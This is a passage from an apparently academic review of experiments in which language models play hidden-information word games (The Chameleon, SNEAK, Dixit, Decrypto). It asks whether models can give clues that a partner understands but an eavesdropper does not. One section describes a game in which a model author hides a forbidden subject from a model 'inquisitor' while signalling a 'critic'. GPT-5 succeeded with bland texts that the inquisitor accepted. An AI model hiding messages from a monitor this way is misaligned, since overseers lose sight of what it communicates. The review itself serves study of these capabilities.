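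A concealing team fails at the vote. The chameleon can average the distributions for all K words and draw its clue from the average. If the distributions are nearly the same, this clue looks like everyone else's, and the team can do little better than pick one of the N players at random. Karabag and colleagues give this limit:

P(team wins) ≤ 1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) × √((K − 1)α/K)

The proof divides by N one time too many, so the fraction in the second term should be (N − 1)/N. With four players, 16 words and α = 0.01, the correct limit is 32%, not 27%. The main conclusion still holds, because both versions approach 1/N as α shrinks.

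A concealing team does at least protect its secret. The chance of naming the secret from the team's N − 1 clues is at most

1/K + ((K − 1)/K) × √((N − 1)α)

which is 22% for the same numbers. A blind guess would be right 6% of the time.

A revealing team usually catches the chameleon but then loses on the second chance. The chameleon can compare the possible secrets two at a time, checking which of the two better explains the clues it has heard. With enough clues, the true secret wins all its comparisons. The published limit is

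P(team wins) ≤ 6(K − 1) × exp(−(N − 1)αφ/2)

where φ is at least 2 and grows as the clues point more consistently to the true secret. This formula also has a mistake. An earlier step of the proof has α²/16 where the final line has α/2, which is much larger. After correction, the limit for four players and 16 words is above 100% unless the clues are almost perfectly revealing, so it is useful only for larger groups. The team's chance still falls exponentially as players are added.

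A simpler calculation shows why extra clues are so dangerous. Suppose every clue fits the secret and also fits each of the other 15 words with a fixed probability. The chameleon crosses out every word that fails to fit some clue, then picks at random from the rest. It names the secret this often:

| Chance that a clue fits another word | After 1 clue | After 3 clues | After 7 clues |
|---|---|---|---|
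| 1/2 | 12% | 44% | 94% |
| 1/4 | 25% | 89% | over 99% |

The chameleon hears three clues from the team in a four-player game and seven in an eight-player game. A clue that fits half the list seems safe to the player giving it, but seven such clues together nearly always identify the secret word.

### Ignoring the secret, and a better strategy

The most extreme concealing strategy is to ignore the secret altogether. Every player on the team gives the same clue whatever the word is, such as the name of the category, and then votes for whoever spoke first. The chameleon is the first speaker with probability 1/N. It has learned nothing, so it guesses wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, and the team wins with probability

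(K − 1)/(NK)

For four players and 16 words, this is 15/64, or about 23%.

A team can do better if its players build on each other's clues. Karabag and colleagues describe a strategy in which each speaker rules out some of the remaining words at random, but never the secret word. With four players and 15 words, each speaker rules out three, so the list shrinks to 12, then 9, 6 and 3.

The chameleon must also rule out three words, and it may rule out the secret by accident. If it does, the rest of the team notices, stops giving information and votes for the chameleon. If it doesn't, the team votes for the first speaker, as before.

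The chameleon's risk of ruling out the secret depends on when it speaks:

| Chameleon's position | Words left before its turn | Chance that it rules out the secret |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 20% |
| Second | 12 | 25% |
| Third | 9 | 33% |
| Fourth | 6 | 50% |

The average is about 32%. There is also a 20% chance that the chameleon speaks first and leaves the secret on the list, and the team then votes for the chameleon anyway. In total, the team catches the chameleon 52% of the time. A caught chameleon can narrow the secret down to three words, so it guesses wrong two times in three, and the team wins about 35% of its games.

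The general guarantee, with a natural logarithm and with *l* standing for K/(N + 1), is

P(team wins) ≥ ((log(N + 1) + 0.4)/N) × (*l* − 1)/*l*

For this game, *l* is 3 and the guarantee is about 33%, slightly below the exact figure because the proof approximates a sum. A team that ignored the secret would win 23% of the same games. The advantage grows with the number of players, roughly in proportion to log N.

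Players could hardly follow this strategy in ordinary language. The first clue would have to fit exactly 12 of the 15 words, including the secret, and everyone would have to agree on which 12, which requires a codebook. But people can approximate the strategy by giving a clue that excludes a few words and leaves the next speaker room to exclude a few more.

### Six models, 100 games each

For the experiments, Karabag and colleagues used the game's 20 original categories and 54 more written by GPT-4o, each with 16 words. Three copies of one model formed the team, and the chameleon was either a fourth copy or GPT-5. Each pairing played 100 games, with the category, secret word and speaking order drawn at random.

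| Team | Chameleon | Team catches the chameleon | Caught chameleon names the secret | Team wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
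| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | GPT-5 | 23% | 91% | 2% |

No team came close to 23%. The GPT-5 team caught the GPT-5 chameleon in 64% of games, well above the 25% expected by chance, but won none of them because the chameleon named the secret word every time. If the chameleon had guessed blindly, the team would have won 60% of the games with the same votes.

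The GPT-5 result rests on 84 games, because the researchers discarded any game in which a model produced more than 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. They also discarded between 11 and 17 games for Gemini's teams, and at most five for the others. The discarded games can't explain a record this bad, since a team with a true win rate of 4% would go 84 games without a win only about 3% of the time.

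GPT-5 was harder to catch than the other chameleons. Each of the other five teams caught GPT-5 13 to 23 percentage points less often than it caught a copy of its own model. Against GPT-5, the Llama and Qwen teams voted no better than chance. A chameleon that works out the secret from the first clues can give a convincing clue of its own, so a team that leaks the secret can also lose the vote.

The most successful team in the table was Qwen3 playing against itself, at 11%, but its clues weren't necessarily more careful. When GPT-5 replaced Qwen3 as the chameleon, the share of caught chameleons that named the secret rose from 71% to 91%, which suggests that Qwen3 had missed information in the clues.

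Llama 3.1 70B also played against itself in groups of different sizes. The last column below gives the win rate of a team that ignores the secret.

| Players | Team catches the chameleon | Caught chameleon names the secret | Team wins | Ignoring the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 79% | 14% | 31% |
| 4 | 44% | 86% | 6% | 23% |
| 6 | 40% | 92% | 3% | 16% |
| 8 | 27% | 89% | 3% | 12% |

Karabag and colleagues note that the falling win rate fits their theory, but this is weak support, because almost any team would do worse with more suspects. Llama caught the chameleon about twice as often as chance at every group size. The chameleon seemed to guess better in larger groups, where it hears more clues, but the eight-player figure comes from only about 27 caught chameleons.

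### How much the first clue gives away

To find out which clues revealed the secret word, the researchers took the clues from 100 games between copies of GPT-4.1 and varied which ones the chameleon saw. The chameleon named the word about 85% of the time when it saw only the first team member's clue, and about 95% of the time when it saw all three.

Some of Llama's clues show that a single word can reveal the secret. When the secret word was "Burger King", on a list of fast food chains, the team said "Whopper", "Bun" and "Patty". "Whopper" is a Burger King product and gives the answer away immediately. "Bun" and "Patty" would have fitted several other chains on the list.

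The researchers tested whether later clues added little only because the chameleon could already identify the word from the first one. When they showed it a later player's clue without the first, its accuracy dropped considerably, so later clues reveal less on their own.

Karabag and colleagues suggest that the later speakers may have noticed the problem and changed their strategy. Alternatively, the first speaker may take the most obvious word and the others look for something different, even though the rules allow them to repeat a clue. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the first clue with a vague one. A later speaker avoiding repetition would then give the obvious clue, while one protecting the secret would stay vague.

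The chameleon doesn't need a language model's knowledge of words to benefit from these clues. For games between copies of GPT-4o, the researchers estimated how well a clue fitted each word by counting web pages:

P(clue given word) ≈ pages containing both / pages containing the word

They multiplied the estimates for successive clues and ranked the 16 words. After a single clue, the secret ranked first about 40% of the time, compared with 6% for a blind guess. A GPT-4o chameleon that heard every clue named the secret 87% of the time. Much of the leak therefore comes from ordinary associations that any eavesdropper could look up, and doesn't depend on the chameleon being a copy of the speaker.

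### Is 23% a fair comparison?

The team that wins 23% of its games has agreed on a strategy beforehand, which the language models had no chance to do. Karabag and colleagues argue that copies of one model reason alike. They also point out that players without an agreement could do anything, and that even perfectly rational players might find several good strategies and have no way to settle on one.

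The plan to accuse the first speaker is an unnecessary part of the agreement. If nobody's clue contains any information and everyone votes at random, each player is equally likely to be accused, so the team still catches the chameleon 1/N of the time. Players can also use this strategy without breaking the prompt's rules. They have to give a word related to the secret and may repeat each other, so all four could give the name of the category.

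But the whole team has to be vague. If one player gives the category name as its clue and the other two give plain clues, the chameleon learns the secret from them, and the vague player looks like the chameleon. A player that expects plain clues from its partners therefore gains little by being vague. No single model could have raised its team's win rate to 23%, so the low win rates don't directly measure how badly each speaker misjudged its listeners.

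Copies of a model might settle on the same strategy without discussing it. They would do so without a reason to rely on thinking alike, because the prompts tell each model that it has three other players but not that they are copies. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players try to choose the same option without communicating. The models often matched or beat people, though people did clearly better on one of the two sets of questions. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups.

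This only partly supports the argument about copies. In those games any shared answer wins, but in The Chameleon a team can converge on a losing strategy, as three copies do when they all give plain clues. More reasoning may not lead them to a better one, since Aharon and colleagues found that it didn't improve coordination. One model often reasoned at length and then used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in a shuffled list.

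Caught chameleons named the secret between 71% and 100% of the time, when a blind guess would have been right 6% of the time. This supports Karabag and colleagues' claim that the models reveal too much, regardless of the 23% figure. Their further claim, that the models "may lack rationality", is less secure because it relies on the comparison with 23%, which assumes that three separate players could choose a strategy together. A comparison with human teams, who can't agree on a strategy either, would be fairer, but the study doesn't include one.

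### The same game with a discussion

The chameleon also won most games in separate experiments that restored the discussion before the vote. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 social games, including a five-player version of The Chameleon with 16 words. When one model filled every seat, the chameleon won between 90% and 100% of games. For all ten models, the team therefore won at most 10%, again less than the 19% it would win by ignoring the secret.

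The rules account for much of this. He, Zhou and Sap had models play each other and rated each side on the Elo scale, which is used to compare chess players' strength. With random moves, the chameleon already led by 200 points, equivalent to winning about 76% of the time. The models' play added another 138 points on average, which would raise the win rate to roughly 87%.

Many of the models also failed to identify the chameleon in the vote. A random vote for another player finds the chameleon 25% of the time, and only three models reliably did better: GPT-5-mini at 82%, GPT-4o at 57% and Gemma3-27B at 37%.

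Five of the ten models sometimes gave the secret itself as their clue. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in every game, and in one of them all four members of its team gave the secret, "sleet". GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret as a clue, but GPT-5-mini named it during the discussion in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. In one game, the GPT-5-mini team hinted at "rugby" with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then a player remarked that all four clues pointed to rugby.

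This kind of slip is easy to make during the discussion, because the natural way to defend a clue is to explain how it fits the secret. The prompt may have made it more likely, because it lists the chameleon as one of the players in the discussion but, as He, Zhou and Sap acknowledge, doesn't warn the others that the chameleon reads their messages. A model that named the secret may have overlooked the eavesdropper entirely, which is a different mistake from underestimating how much a clue reveals.

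In games where no one gave the secret as a clue, caught chameleons named it 63% of the time if it had come up in the discussion and 15% of the time if it hadn't. The second figure is far lower than any that Karabag and colleagues report. The clues may have been vaguer in those games, but many of the chameleons were also small models, and even 63% is low when another player has just said the answer.

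As in Decrypto, a team's results depend heavily on the eavesdropper, and a training study shows how large this effect can be. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three other hidden-role games, then had it play The Chameleon against Gemma-3-27B. These are the results when Qwen was the chameleon and Gemma's team caught it:

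| Qwen3-4B's training | Caught chameleon names the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Imitating the turns of winning players | 78% |
| Imitation, then 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 92% |
| Imitation, then 240 steps of reinforcement learning | 37% |

Gemma gave the team's clues in every row. The last version of Qwen had trained for too long and sometimes talked nonsense. In one game it guessed "moo", its own clue. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because Gemma didn't catch the chameleon in the same games each time. But an evaluator who looked only at the last two rows could easily conclude that Gemma had become much better at keeping secrets.

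Before its training, Qwen3-4B was a bad guesser and an even worse speaker. In a game where the secret was "handball", its team gave the clue "handball" three times. Almost any chameleon can use a clue like that, but "Bun" for "Burger King" might help some chameleons and not others. Avsian and Heck's test scores one clue at a time, which makes it easier to test different speakers against the same eavesdropper.

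## Scoring single clues for usefulness and leakage

In SNEAK, Avsian and Heck leave out the vote, discussion and other speakers from the game The Chameleon, so other players' mistakes don't affect the score. Every model gives clues for the same 1,394 cases.

The words come from a study in which people named as many members of a category as they could in a limited time. SNEAK takes the most common answers for 117 categories, usually 12 words each, and uses every word in turn as the secret. Some answers don't strictly belong to their category, such as eggs, chocolate and Cadbury in the list of dairy products. The researchers chose the five decoys by searching WordNet, a database of word meanings, for terms related to many of the words in the category.

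### How the scoring works

Three language models, Mixtral-8x7B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, act as evaluators, and each plays both the partner and the eavesdropper. The software labels the options with letters and reads the probability that the evaluator assigns to each letter. The evaluators therefore answer without writing out any reasoning.

Let p be the probability that the partner gives to the real clue, out of six clues, and q the probability that the eavesdropper gives to the secret, out of 12 words. Then

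utility = (p − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6)

leakage = (q − 1/12) / (1 − 1/12)

combined score = utility × (1 − leakage)

Utility and leakage are 0 for a blind guess and 1 for certainty, and negative results count as 0. Avsian and Heck multiply both scores by 100 and average them over evaluators and cases. They also report a stricter measure, the share of clues that succeed outright. A clue succeeds if the partner ranks the secret word first and the eavesdropper does not.

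In one case, the category is "body of water" and the secret is "ocean". The other words are sea, lake, river, pond, stream, puddle, reservoir, canal, swimming pool, bath and Atlantic Ocean. The clue "salty" scored 66 for utility, 33 for leakage and 33 overall. The simplest explanation is that each evaluator was almost certain of its answers. In that case, two of the three picked out "salty" as partners. As eavesdroppers, one named "ocean" and the other two named something else, probably "sea" or "Atlantic Ocean". Only one evaluator both recognized the clue and missed the secret, so the overall score was a third of the maximum.

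Most of the other examples in the paper also have scores close to zero, a third, two thirds or one:

| Secret | Clue | Utility | Leakage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | fetch | 100 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| psychology | mind | 100 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| ocean | salty | 66.4 | 33.3 | 33.1 |
| happy | birthday | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| green | grass | 66.5 | 100 | 0 |

All three evaluators worked out "green" from the clue "grass", but one of them, strangely, preferred a decoy when it already knew that the secret was green.

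Confident evaluators also give clues credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a clue tells neither listener anything, and both choose an option at random with complete confidence. The partner is right one time in six, which scores 100 for utility, and wrong guesses score zero rather than a negative number. Utility then averages 17, leakage averages 8, and the combined score is about 15. An average score in the low twenties is therefore not far above what an uninformative clue could earn.

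### What the models and baselines scored

Avsian and Heck tested nine models, of which this table shows six. They also scored clues from people and from three simple methods:

| Source of the clues | Utility | Leakage | Combined | Succeed outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (best of three answers) | 91 | 34 | 59 | 55% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92 | 59 | 35 | 34% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 95 | 67 | 29 | 29% |
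| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 75 | 24 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 | 10 | 10% |
| Synonym of the category name | 31 | 8 | 28 | 30% |
| Synonym of the secret | 76 | 71 | 12 | 12% |
| Random word | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7% |

Most of the models gave clues that the partner nearly always recognized but that usually also revealed the secret to the eavesdropper. DeepSeek's clues leaked slightly more than synonyms of the secret did.

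The combined score is averaged over individual clues, so it can't be calculated from average utility and average leakage. Claude scores 22, lower than the 27 or so one would expect from its utility of 88 and leakage of 69, because the partner was more likely to miss the clues that the eavesdropper missed.

A synonym of the category name scores 28, higher than seven of the nine models, even though it contains nothing about the secret. This score depends on the decoys. Such a clue should have a utility of about 17, the figure for lucky guesses, but it has 31, probably because the WordNet decoys were less natural and the partner often chose the synonym as the least bad option.

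In an appendix, Avsian and Heck replaced the decoys with broad terms written by a language model. The synonym's utility fell to 16, almost exactly chance, and its combined score fell to 14. The six models they rescored changed much less, with Gemma dropping from 35 to 32, and all six now beat the synonym. Avsian and Heck conclude that SNEAK is robust to the choice of decoys, which is mostly true of the models' scores but not of how they compare with the synonym.

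Two rows in the main results look like errors in the experiment. One is Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which scored only slightly better than random words. That is unlikely for a model that can follow the instructions. If 9% of its clues were as good as Claude's and the rest were no better than random words, it would score about 15, 13 and 8, close to its actual 15, 12 and 10. The software looks for the clue between two tags and records a failure if it can't find them, so many of Gemini's answers may have been missing or cut short, and the row isn't good evidence about how Gemini gives clues.

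GPT-5.4's leakage is 50 in the main results but 69 in the results with new decoys. The eavesdropper never sees the decoys, so changing them can't affect leakage, and the other five models' leakage moved by at most 0.3 points. The two GPT-5.4 figures must therefore come from different sets of clues. The higher figure is more plausible, since GPT-5.4's leakage was also 68 or 69 with each of the three more elaborate prompting methods that Avsian and Heck tried. Its combined score is about 21 in both sets of results, so its overall standing doesn't change, but its clues probably leaked at least as much as Claude's.

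### How well the evaluators match human listeners

To check the evaluators, Avsian and Heck asked five people to play each listener for one case from every category. They compared the evaluators' answers with the answer that the most people gave:

| | Partner | Eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular human answer is correct | 89% | 68% |
| Evaluators agree with the most popular answer | 89% | 67% |
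| Evaluators agree when most people gave the same answer | 92% | 74% |
| Correlation between evaluators' probabilities and people's votes | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The evaluators are reasonable substitutes for human partners but weaker ones for human eavesdroppers. A correlation of 0.39 means an evaluator's confidence in the secret accounts for only about 15% of the variation in how many people guessed it. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because five votes are a rough measure of how easy a clue is. People also disagreed with each other much more as eavesdroppers than as partners.

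The most popular of five answers is also a demanding standard, because it was right 68% of the time, while individual eavesdroppers were right only 45% of the time. Many individual people might therefore fail to guess the secret from a clue that leaks it to an evaluator.

Absolute scores also depend on the evaluator. Claude's leakage is 57 when Mixtral is the eavesdropper and 77 when Llama is. Every model gets its lowest utility and its lowest leakage with Mixtral as the evaluator, although Avsian and Heck write that no evaluator is consistently harsher or more lenient. The evaluators rank the speakers in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.90, so SNEAK is better at comparing speakers than at measuring how often a real eavesdropper would learn the secret.

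### The people had different instructions

The people and the models in Avsian and Heck's comparison had different instructions, and only the people had several attempts. The comparison therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that people beat every model by a large margin.

The models' prompt instructs them to give a clue that will "strongly hint at the secret word" and help distinguish it from the other words on the list. They should avoid clues that fit many of the words and consider which property "uniquely characterizes" the secret. They may not use the word itself, direct synonyms, translations or spelling hints. The prompt names the game, so a model may be able to infer that a chameleon is listening, but the prompt does not instruct it to keep anyone from guessing the secret.

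The form for human speakers does ask for this. It describes the goal as a clue that a partner would recognize but that makes the secret hard to guess confidently for someone who doesn't know it. It says the clue shouldn't make the answer obvious to someone seeing the list for the first time, and it warns against naming the most distinctive feature if that would give the secret away. The models' prompt requests the kind of clue this form discourages, so "fetch" for "dog" follows the models' instructions well but scores almost nothing.

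Three people then gave a clue for each of 117 cases, and Avsian and Heck kept whichever clue scored highest. They describe the result as an approximate upper bound on human performance, but they compare it with models that had one attempt per case. (The paper also describes the human clues as single words, but the form allowed up to five, as the models' prompt did.)

How much the extra attempts helped depends on how similar the three answers were. If each answer had the same, independent chance s of succeeding, the chance that at least one of three succeeds would be

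1 − (1 − s)³

Setting this to 55% gives s = 23%, the same as DeepSeek's success rate and well below Gemma's 34%. But some cases are easier than others, so the three answers tend to succeed or fail together, and a typical human answer must have succeeded more than 23% of the time and at most 55%. The published figures don't show where in that range it falls, or whether one person's clue is usually better than one of Gemma's.

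A fair test would give the models the same instructions as the people and report the average answer. If the models still leaked much more than people, different instructions could not explain the gap. Without that test, SNEAK shows that models can find clues that single out a word, but gives little evidence of whether they can limit what they reveal when asked to.

### Reaching some listeners and not others

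In tests based on the board game Dixit, the speaker must avoid making the clue too obvious. Each player has a hand of cards with dreamlike pictures. The speaker secretly chooses one and gives a clue for it, and each of the other players adds a card from their own hand that fits the clue. After the cards are shuffled and revealed, the other players vote for the one they think is the speaker's. The speaker scores only if some but not all of them find the card. No player is designated as the partner or the eavesdropper, so the speaker can succeed just by giving a moderately difficult clue.

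Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, had seven models play a version of this game with 156 computer-generated pictures. The prompt explains the scoring and tells the speaker to aim for some players, but not all, to guess correctly. The models played 100 four-player games, so each clue had three listeners:

| Speaker | All three find the card | None do | Some but not all |
|---|---|---|---|
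| Gemma-3-27B | 52% | 8% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 3% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 2% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 2% | 23% |

Although the models were given the goal, most of their clues were obvious. For example, GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department" for a card showing a many-headed dragon, and every listener found the card.

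The speaker succeeds if some but not all listeners find the card. If three listeners each have an independent 50% chance of finding it, the speaker succeeds 75% of the time. If they each have a 90% chance, the success rate falls to 27%, which is about what most of these models achieved. Their clues were far too easy and almost never too hard.

Gemma-3-27B has the best record both here and in SNEAK, although it is much smaller than several of the other models and was the only one in these games that didn't use a built-in reasoning mode. It also gave the most clues that nobody understood. It may tend to write vaguer clues, which would help in both tests even if it were no better at estimating what listeners will guess.

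Letting the speakers see earlier votes helped some of them a little. In a separate set of three-player games, each speaker faced two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. When speakers could remember the last three rounds instead of none, the share of their clues that were obvious to both listeners fell from 92% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 91% to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 93% to 90% for GPT-5. These speakers had a harder task than those in the four-player games, because two copies of one model are likely to choose the same card.

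Ahuja and colleagues didn't test people, but *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) provides an approximate comparison from records of online Dixit games between people. In a sample of 200 four-player rounds, 60% of the human clues led some but not all listeners to the speaker's card. That is well above Gemma's 40%, though the human speakers had different cards and were speaking to other people.

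### What people do differently

For their main comparison, Kommers and colleagues had six open models write clues for the cards human speakers had chosen in 350 five-player rounds. One prompt gave only the rules and the goal. A second, longer prompt told the model to think about how the others would interpret the clue, to use figurative language, and to aim for exactly two of the four listeners.

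Two other language models then rated each clue as too vague, too specific or about right. On a sample of 150 clues, their ratings agreed with a panel of five researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. With the short prompt, the share of clues rated too specific ranged from 28% for Gemma-3-27B to 93% for GLM-4.6V-Flash, compared with 2% for people. With the longer prompt, GLM's share fell to 12%.

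Changing the instructions can therefore greatly alter how much a model's clues give away, which makes the mismatch in SNEAK more serious. The longer prompt changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which part helped. Asking for metaphors might make clues vaguer even without any reasoning about the listeners.

Kommers and colleagues also report that Gemma reached a human level of ambiguity with the longer prompt. The raters judged 98% of its clues and 97% of the human clues to be about right. But Gemma's clues were still much easier to guess than people's, at least for a language model. Before rating each clue, the raters had to guess which card it was for, and they were right for 87% of Gemma's clues and 34% of the human ones. If four listeners each had an independent 87% chance of finding the card, all four would find it 57% of the time, and the speaker would then score nothing.

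Model listeners can be a poor guide to how a single clue will affect people. In an earlier version of the experiment, a panel of four models judged that 60.5% of the human clues would reach some listeners but not all, and the true figure was 60%. Yet the panel and the original players agreed little better than chance about which clues those were. SNEAK's evaluators may have a similar problem, so their averages are more trustworthy than their judgment of any one clue.

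People often used shared culture to divide their listeners. One speaker gave "Let it go" for a picture of a woman in a long blue cloak, and three of the four listeners found it, probably by thinking of the film *Frozen*. For the same card, GLM wrote "A woman in a long blue cloak", and Gemma wrote "Lost in wintry contemplation". The raters judged that 43% of human clues required some cultural knowledge, compared with about 4% of the models' clues, and the longer prompt made no real difference. Balepur, Nguyen and Ki (2025) noticed the same contrast in *Can They Dixit?*, where older models' captions tended to describe the picture literally.

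A reference like "Let it go" is a communal key in Clark and Schaefer's sense, because only people who know the film will understand it. A vague description may also be clear to only some listeners, but the speaker has less control over which ones. That difference would matter much more in The Chameleon or Decrypto, where the speaker has to make a particular listener understand.

### Giving the models something to share

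Ahuja and colleagues tested whether models can use a private key when given one. They gave two copies of a model the same ten short stories, told each copy which other player knew them, and added two players without the stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 30% to 50% fewer obvious clues than they did without the stories. In one round, Gemini had a picture of a turkey and gave the clue "The family meeting was even more awkward than I remembered". The clue referred to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, and only Gemini's partner understood it.

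Even with this help, the speakers earned only about half the available points. Often a clue referred to a story but also described the picture well enough for everyone to find it. The speaker had chosen a suitable story but hadn't checked whether the other listeners could find the picture without it.

In another version, both Gemini and GPT-5 had the stories, but the researchers told neither that the other did. GPT-5 mostly stopped using them, and its average points as speaker fell from 4.8 to 1.2. Gemini still referred to them in 83% of its clues and averaged 6.0 points, slightly more than the 5.4 it averaged when it knew the stories were shared. Its written reasoning showed signs that it had noticed the connection only 5% of the time. Written reasoning can leave things out, but the most likely explanation is that Gemini used the stories because it had them, and they happened to suit its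 partner. A speaker can therefore give clues that the right listener understands without working out what that listener knows.

One way to check is to ask the speaker for a prediction along with the clue. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) does this in a text version of Dixit. The prompt tells the speaker to choose two to four words from a list and predict how confident the partner will be of finding the right scene. The speaker's score depends on the accuracy of that prediction, so a clue that works by luck isn't enough to score well.

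Ahuja and colleagues also tested clues meant for a teammate in a game based on Wavelength, where the speaker hints at a position on a scale, such as 70 on a line from "ephemeral" to "permanent". The speaker wants a teammate with the same stories to guess closer to the target than the opponents do. The six models succeeded with only 29% to 37% of their clues, but success also required the teammate's guess to be within 12.5 points of the target, and ties counted as failures. Without a baseline, such as teams with no stories, it is hard to tell whether the shared stories helped.

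Their last game, which does have a baseline, is the closest to the problem of informing a partner without informing an eavesdropper. An author in an imaginary dictatorship writes up to ten stories, trying to get a critic to read them as being about a forbidden subject and an inquisitor to read them as praise for the state. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays both readers. The critic remembers all the author's earlier stories, while the inquisitor knows the author's background and keeps a record of its own verdicts. The game ends if both readers detect the forbidden subject three times.

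GPT-5 did best, averaging 2.2 successful stories per game. A control author told to write only propaganda averaged 0.4, so the critic occasionally found a hidden message the author hadn't intended. GPT-5's success depended heavily on what the inquisitor already believed. It averaged 3.7 when the author had a loyal background and zero when the author had a record of dissent. Its successful texts always included something other than a story, such as a dull official manual that the inquisitor accepted and the critic took for satire.

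## Separating weak hinting from strong interception

A Decrypto team's success depends as heavily on the eavesdropper as GPT-5's success in the dictatorship game did on the inquisitor. When language models fill all three roles, the eavesdropper usually wins. The table shows how often teams survived all eight turns in Lupu and colleagues' matches. Each figure for a model or word-vector team comes from 96 games. The last row comes from ten recorded games by human teams, which the researchers replayed with different eavesdroppers.

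| Team | Eavesdropper: Llama 3.1-8B | Eavesdropper: Llama 3.1-70B | Eavesdropper: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 4% | 0% |
| Word2Vec | 52% | 15% | 1% |
| GloVe | 63% | 15% | 6% |
| People | 47% | 47% | 37% |

The three language model teams won 8% of their games overall. This could be because the speaker gives poor clues, the partner misreads good ones, the eavesdropper is very good, or the rules make the team's task too hard for anyone.

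The rules make it hard for the team to win, but people can still do it. In the original games, they won four out of ten against Llama 3.1-70B. The best language model team won 4% of its games against the same eavesdropper. If people's true win rate had also been 4%, their chance of winning four or more of the ten games would have been about 1 in 2,000. The rules therefore can't be the main reason that the models' teams lose.

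### Changing one player at a time

An evaluator can find out which player is responsible for a result by replacing one player and keeping the other two fixed. Decrypto suits this method because the two listeners guess separately, so an interception depends on the clues and the eavesdropper, while a miscommunication depends on the clues and the partner.

| Player to replace | What stays the same | What to compare |
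|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper | The recorded clues and the partner's guesses | Interceptions per turn |
| Partner | The recorded clues and the eavesdropper's guesses | Miscommunications per turn |
| Speaker | The two listeners, who play new games | Both |

The comparison has to be per turn because a change in one kind of failure also changes how long the games last. When Lupu and colleagues replaced the human partners with GPT-4o and kept the eavesdropper's guesses the same, interceptions fell from 12 to 8.7 because GPT-4o misunderstood more clues and the games ended sooner.

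A recording is enough to test a new listener, but not a new speaker, because no one has answered the new speaker's clues yet. Avsian and Heck's fixed evaluators solve this problem for single clues. In a full game, the speaker also has to react to earlier turns, so testing a new speaker requires running new games with the same two listeners.

If a team loses to an eavesdropper, the result fits a weak team and a strong eavesdropper equally well. Testing the same eavesdropper against human clues provides a point of reference that helps separate the two explanations.

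### Human clues with other eavesdroppers

The people in the ten games weren't experts. They took turns at one computer and knew that the eavesdropper was an AI. A researcher stayed in the room to stop them from peeking or talking. Against Llama 3.1-70B, the human teams had 11 miscommunications and 12 interceptions, and their games lasted 6.9 turns on average.

Lupu and colleagues then gave the recorded clues to other eavesdroppers, keeping the human partners' guesses. These are averages over three replays of the ten games, except for the first row:

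| Eavesdropper | Interceptions | Games the people won |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B, original games | 12 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1-70B, replayed | 8.3 | 47% |
| GloVe | 9.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-32B | 10.7 | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.0 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0 | 20% |

DeepSeek-R1, a stronger eavesdropper than Llama 3.1-70B, made 15 interceptions, nearly twice as many as Llama made in its replays, and reduced the human teams' win rate from 47% to 20%. Llama's replays are a fairer comparison than its original games because the same model can guess differently when it sees the same clues again.

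However, the win rate is a crude measure of how well the eavesdropper intercepts. The people also won 20% of their games against GloVe, even though it made only nine interceptions, because more of those interceptions happened to fall in games that the people would otherwise have won.

An eavesdropper could change the result in only five games. The published averages and standard errors imply that one weak eavesdropper, a version of Llama 3.1-8B with extra training on theory-of-mind data, made no interceptions in one of its replays. The people still won only five games in that replay, because they lost the other five through their own misunderstandings. R1 therefore beat them, on average, in three of the five games it could affect.

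The interception rates are more informative about the speakers. The next table gives estimates of how often each eavesdropper succeeded on turns after the first, when it had old clues to work from. The figures for human clues come from the replays. Those for Llama 3.1-70B's clues are calculated from the average length of its team's games, assuming that the chance of an interception stays the same after the first turn.

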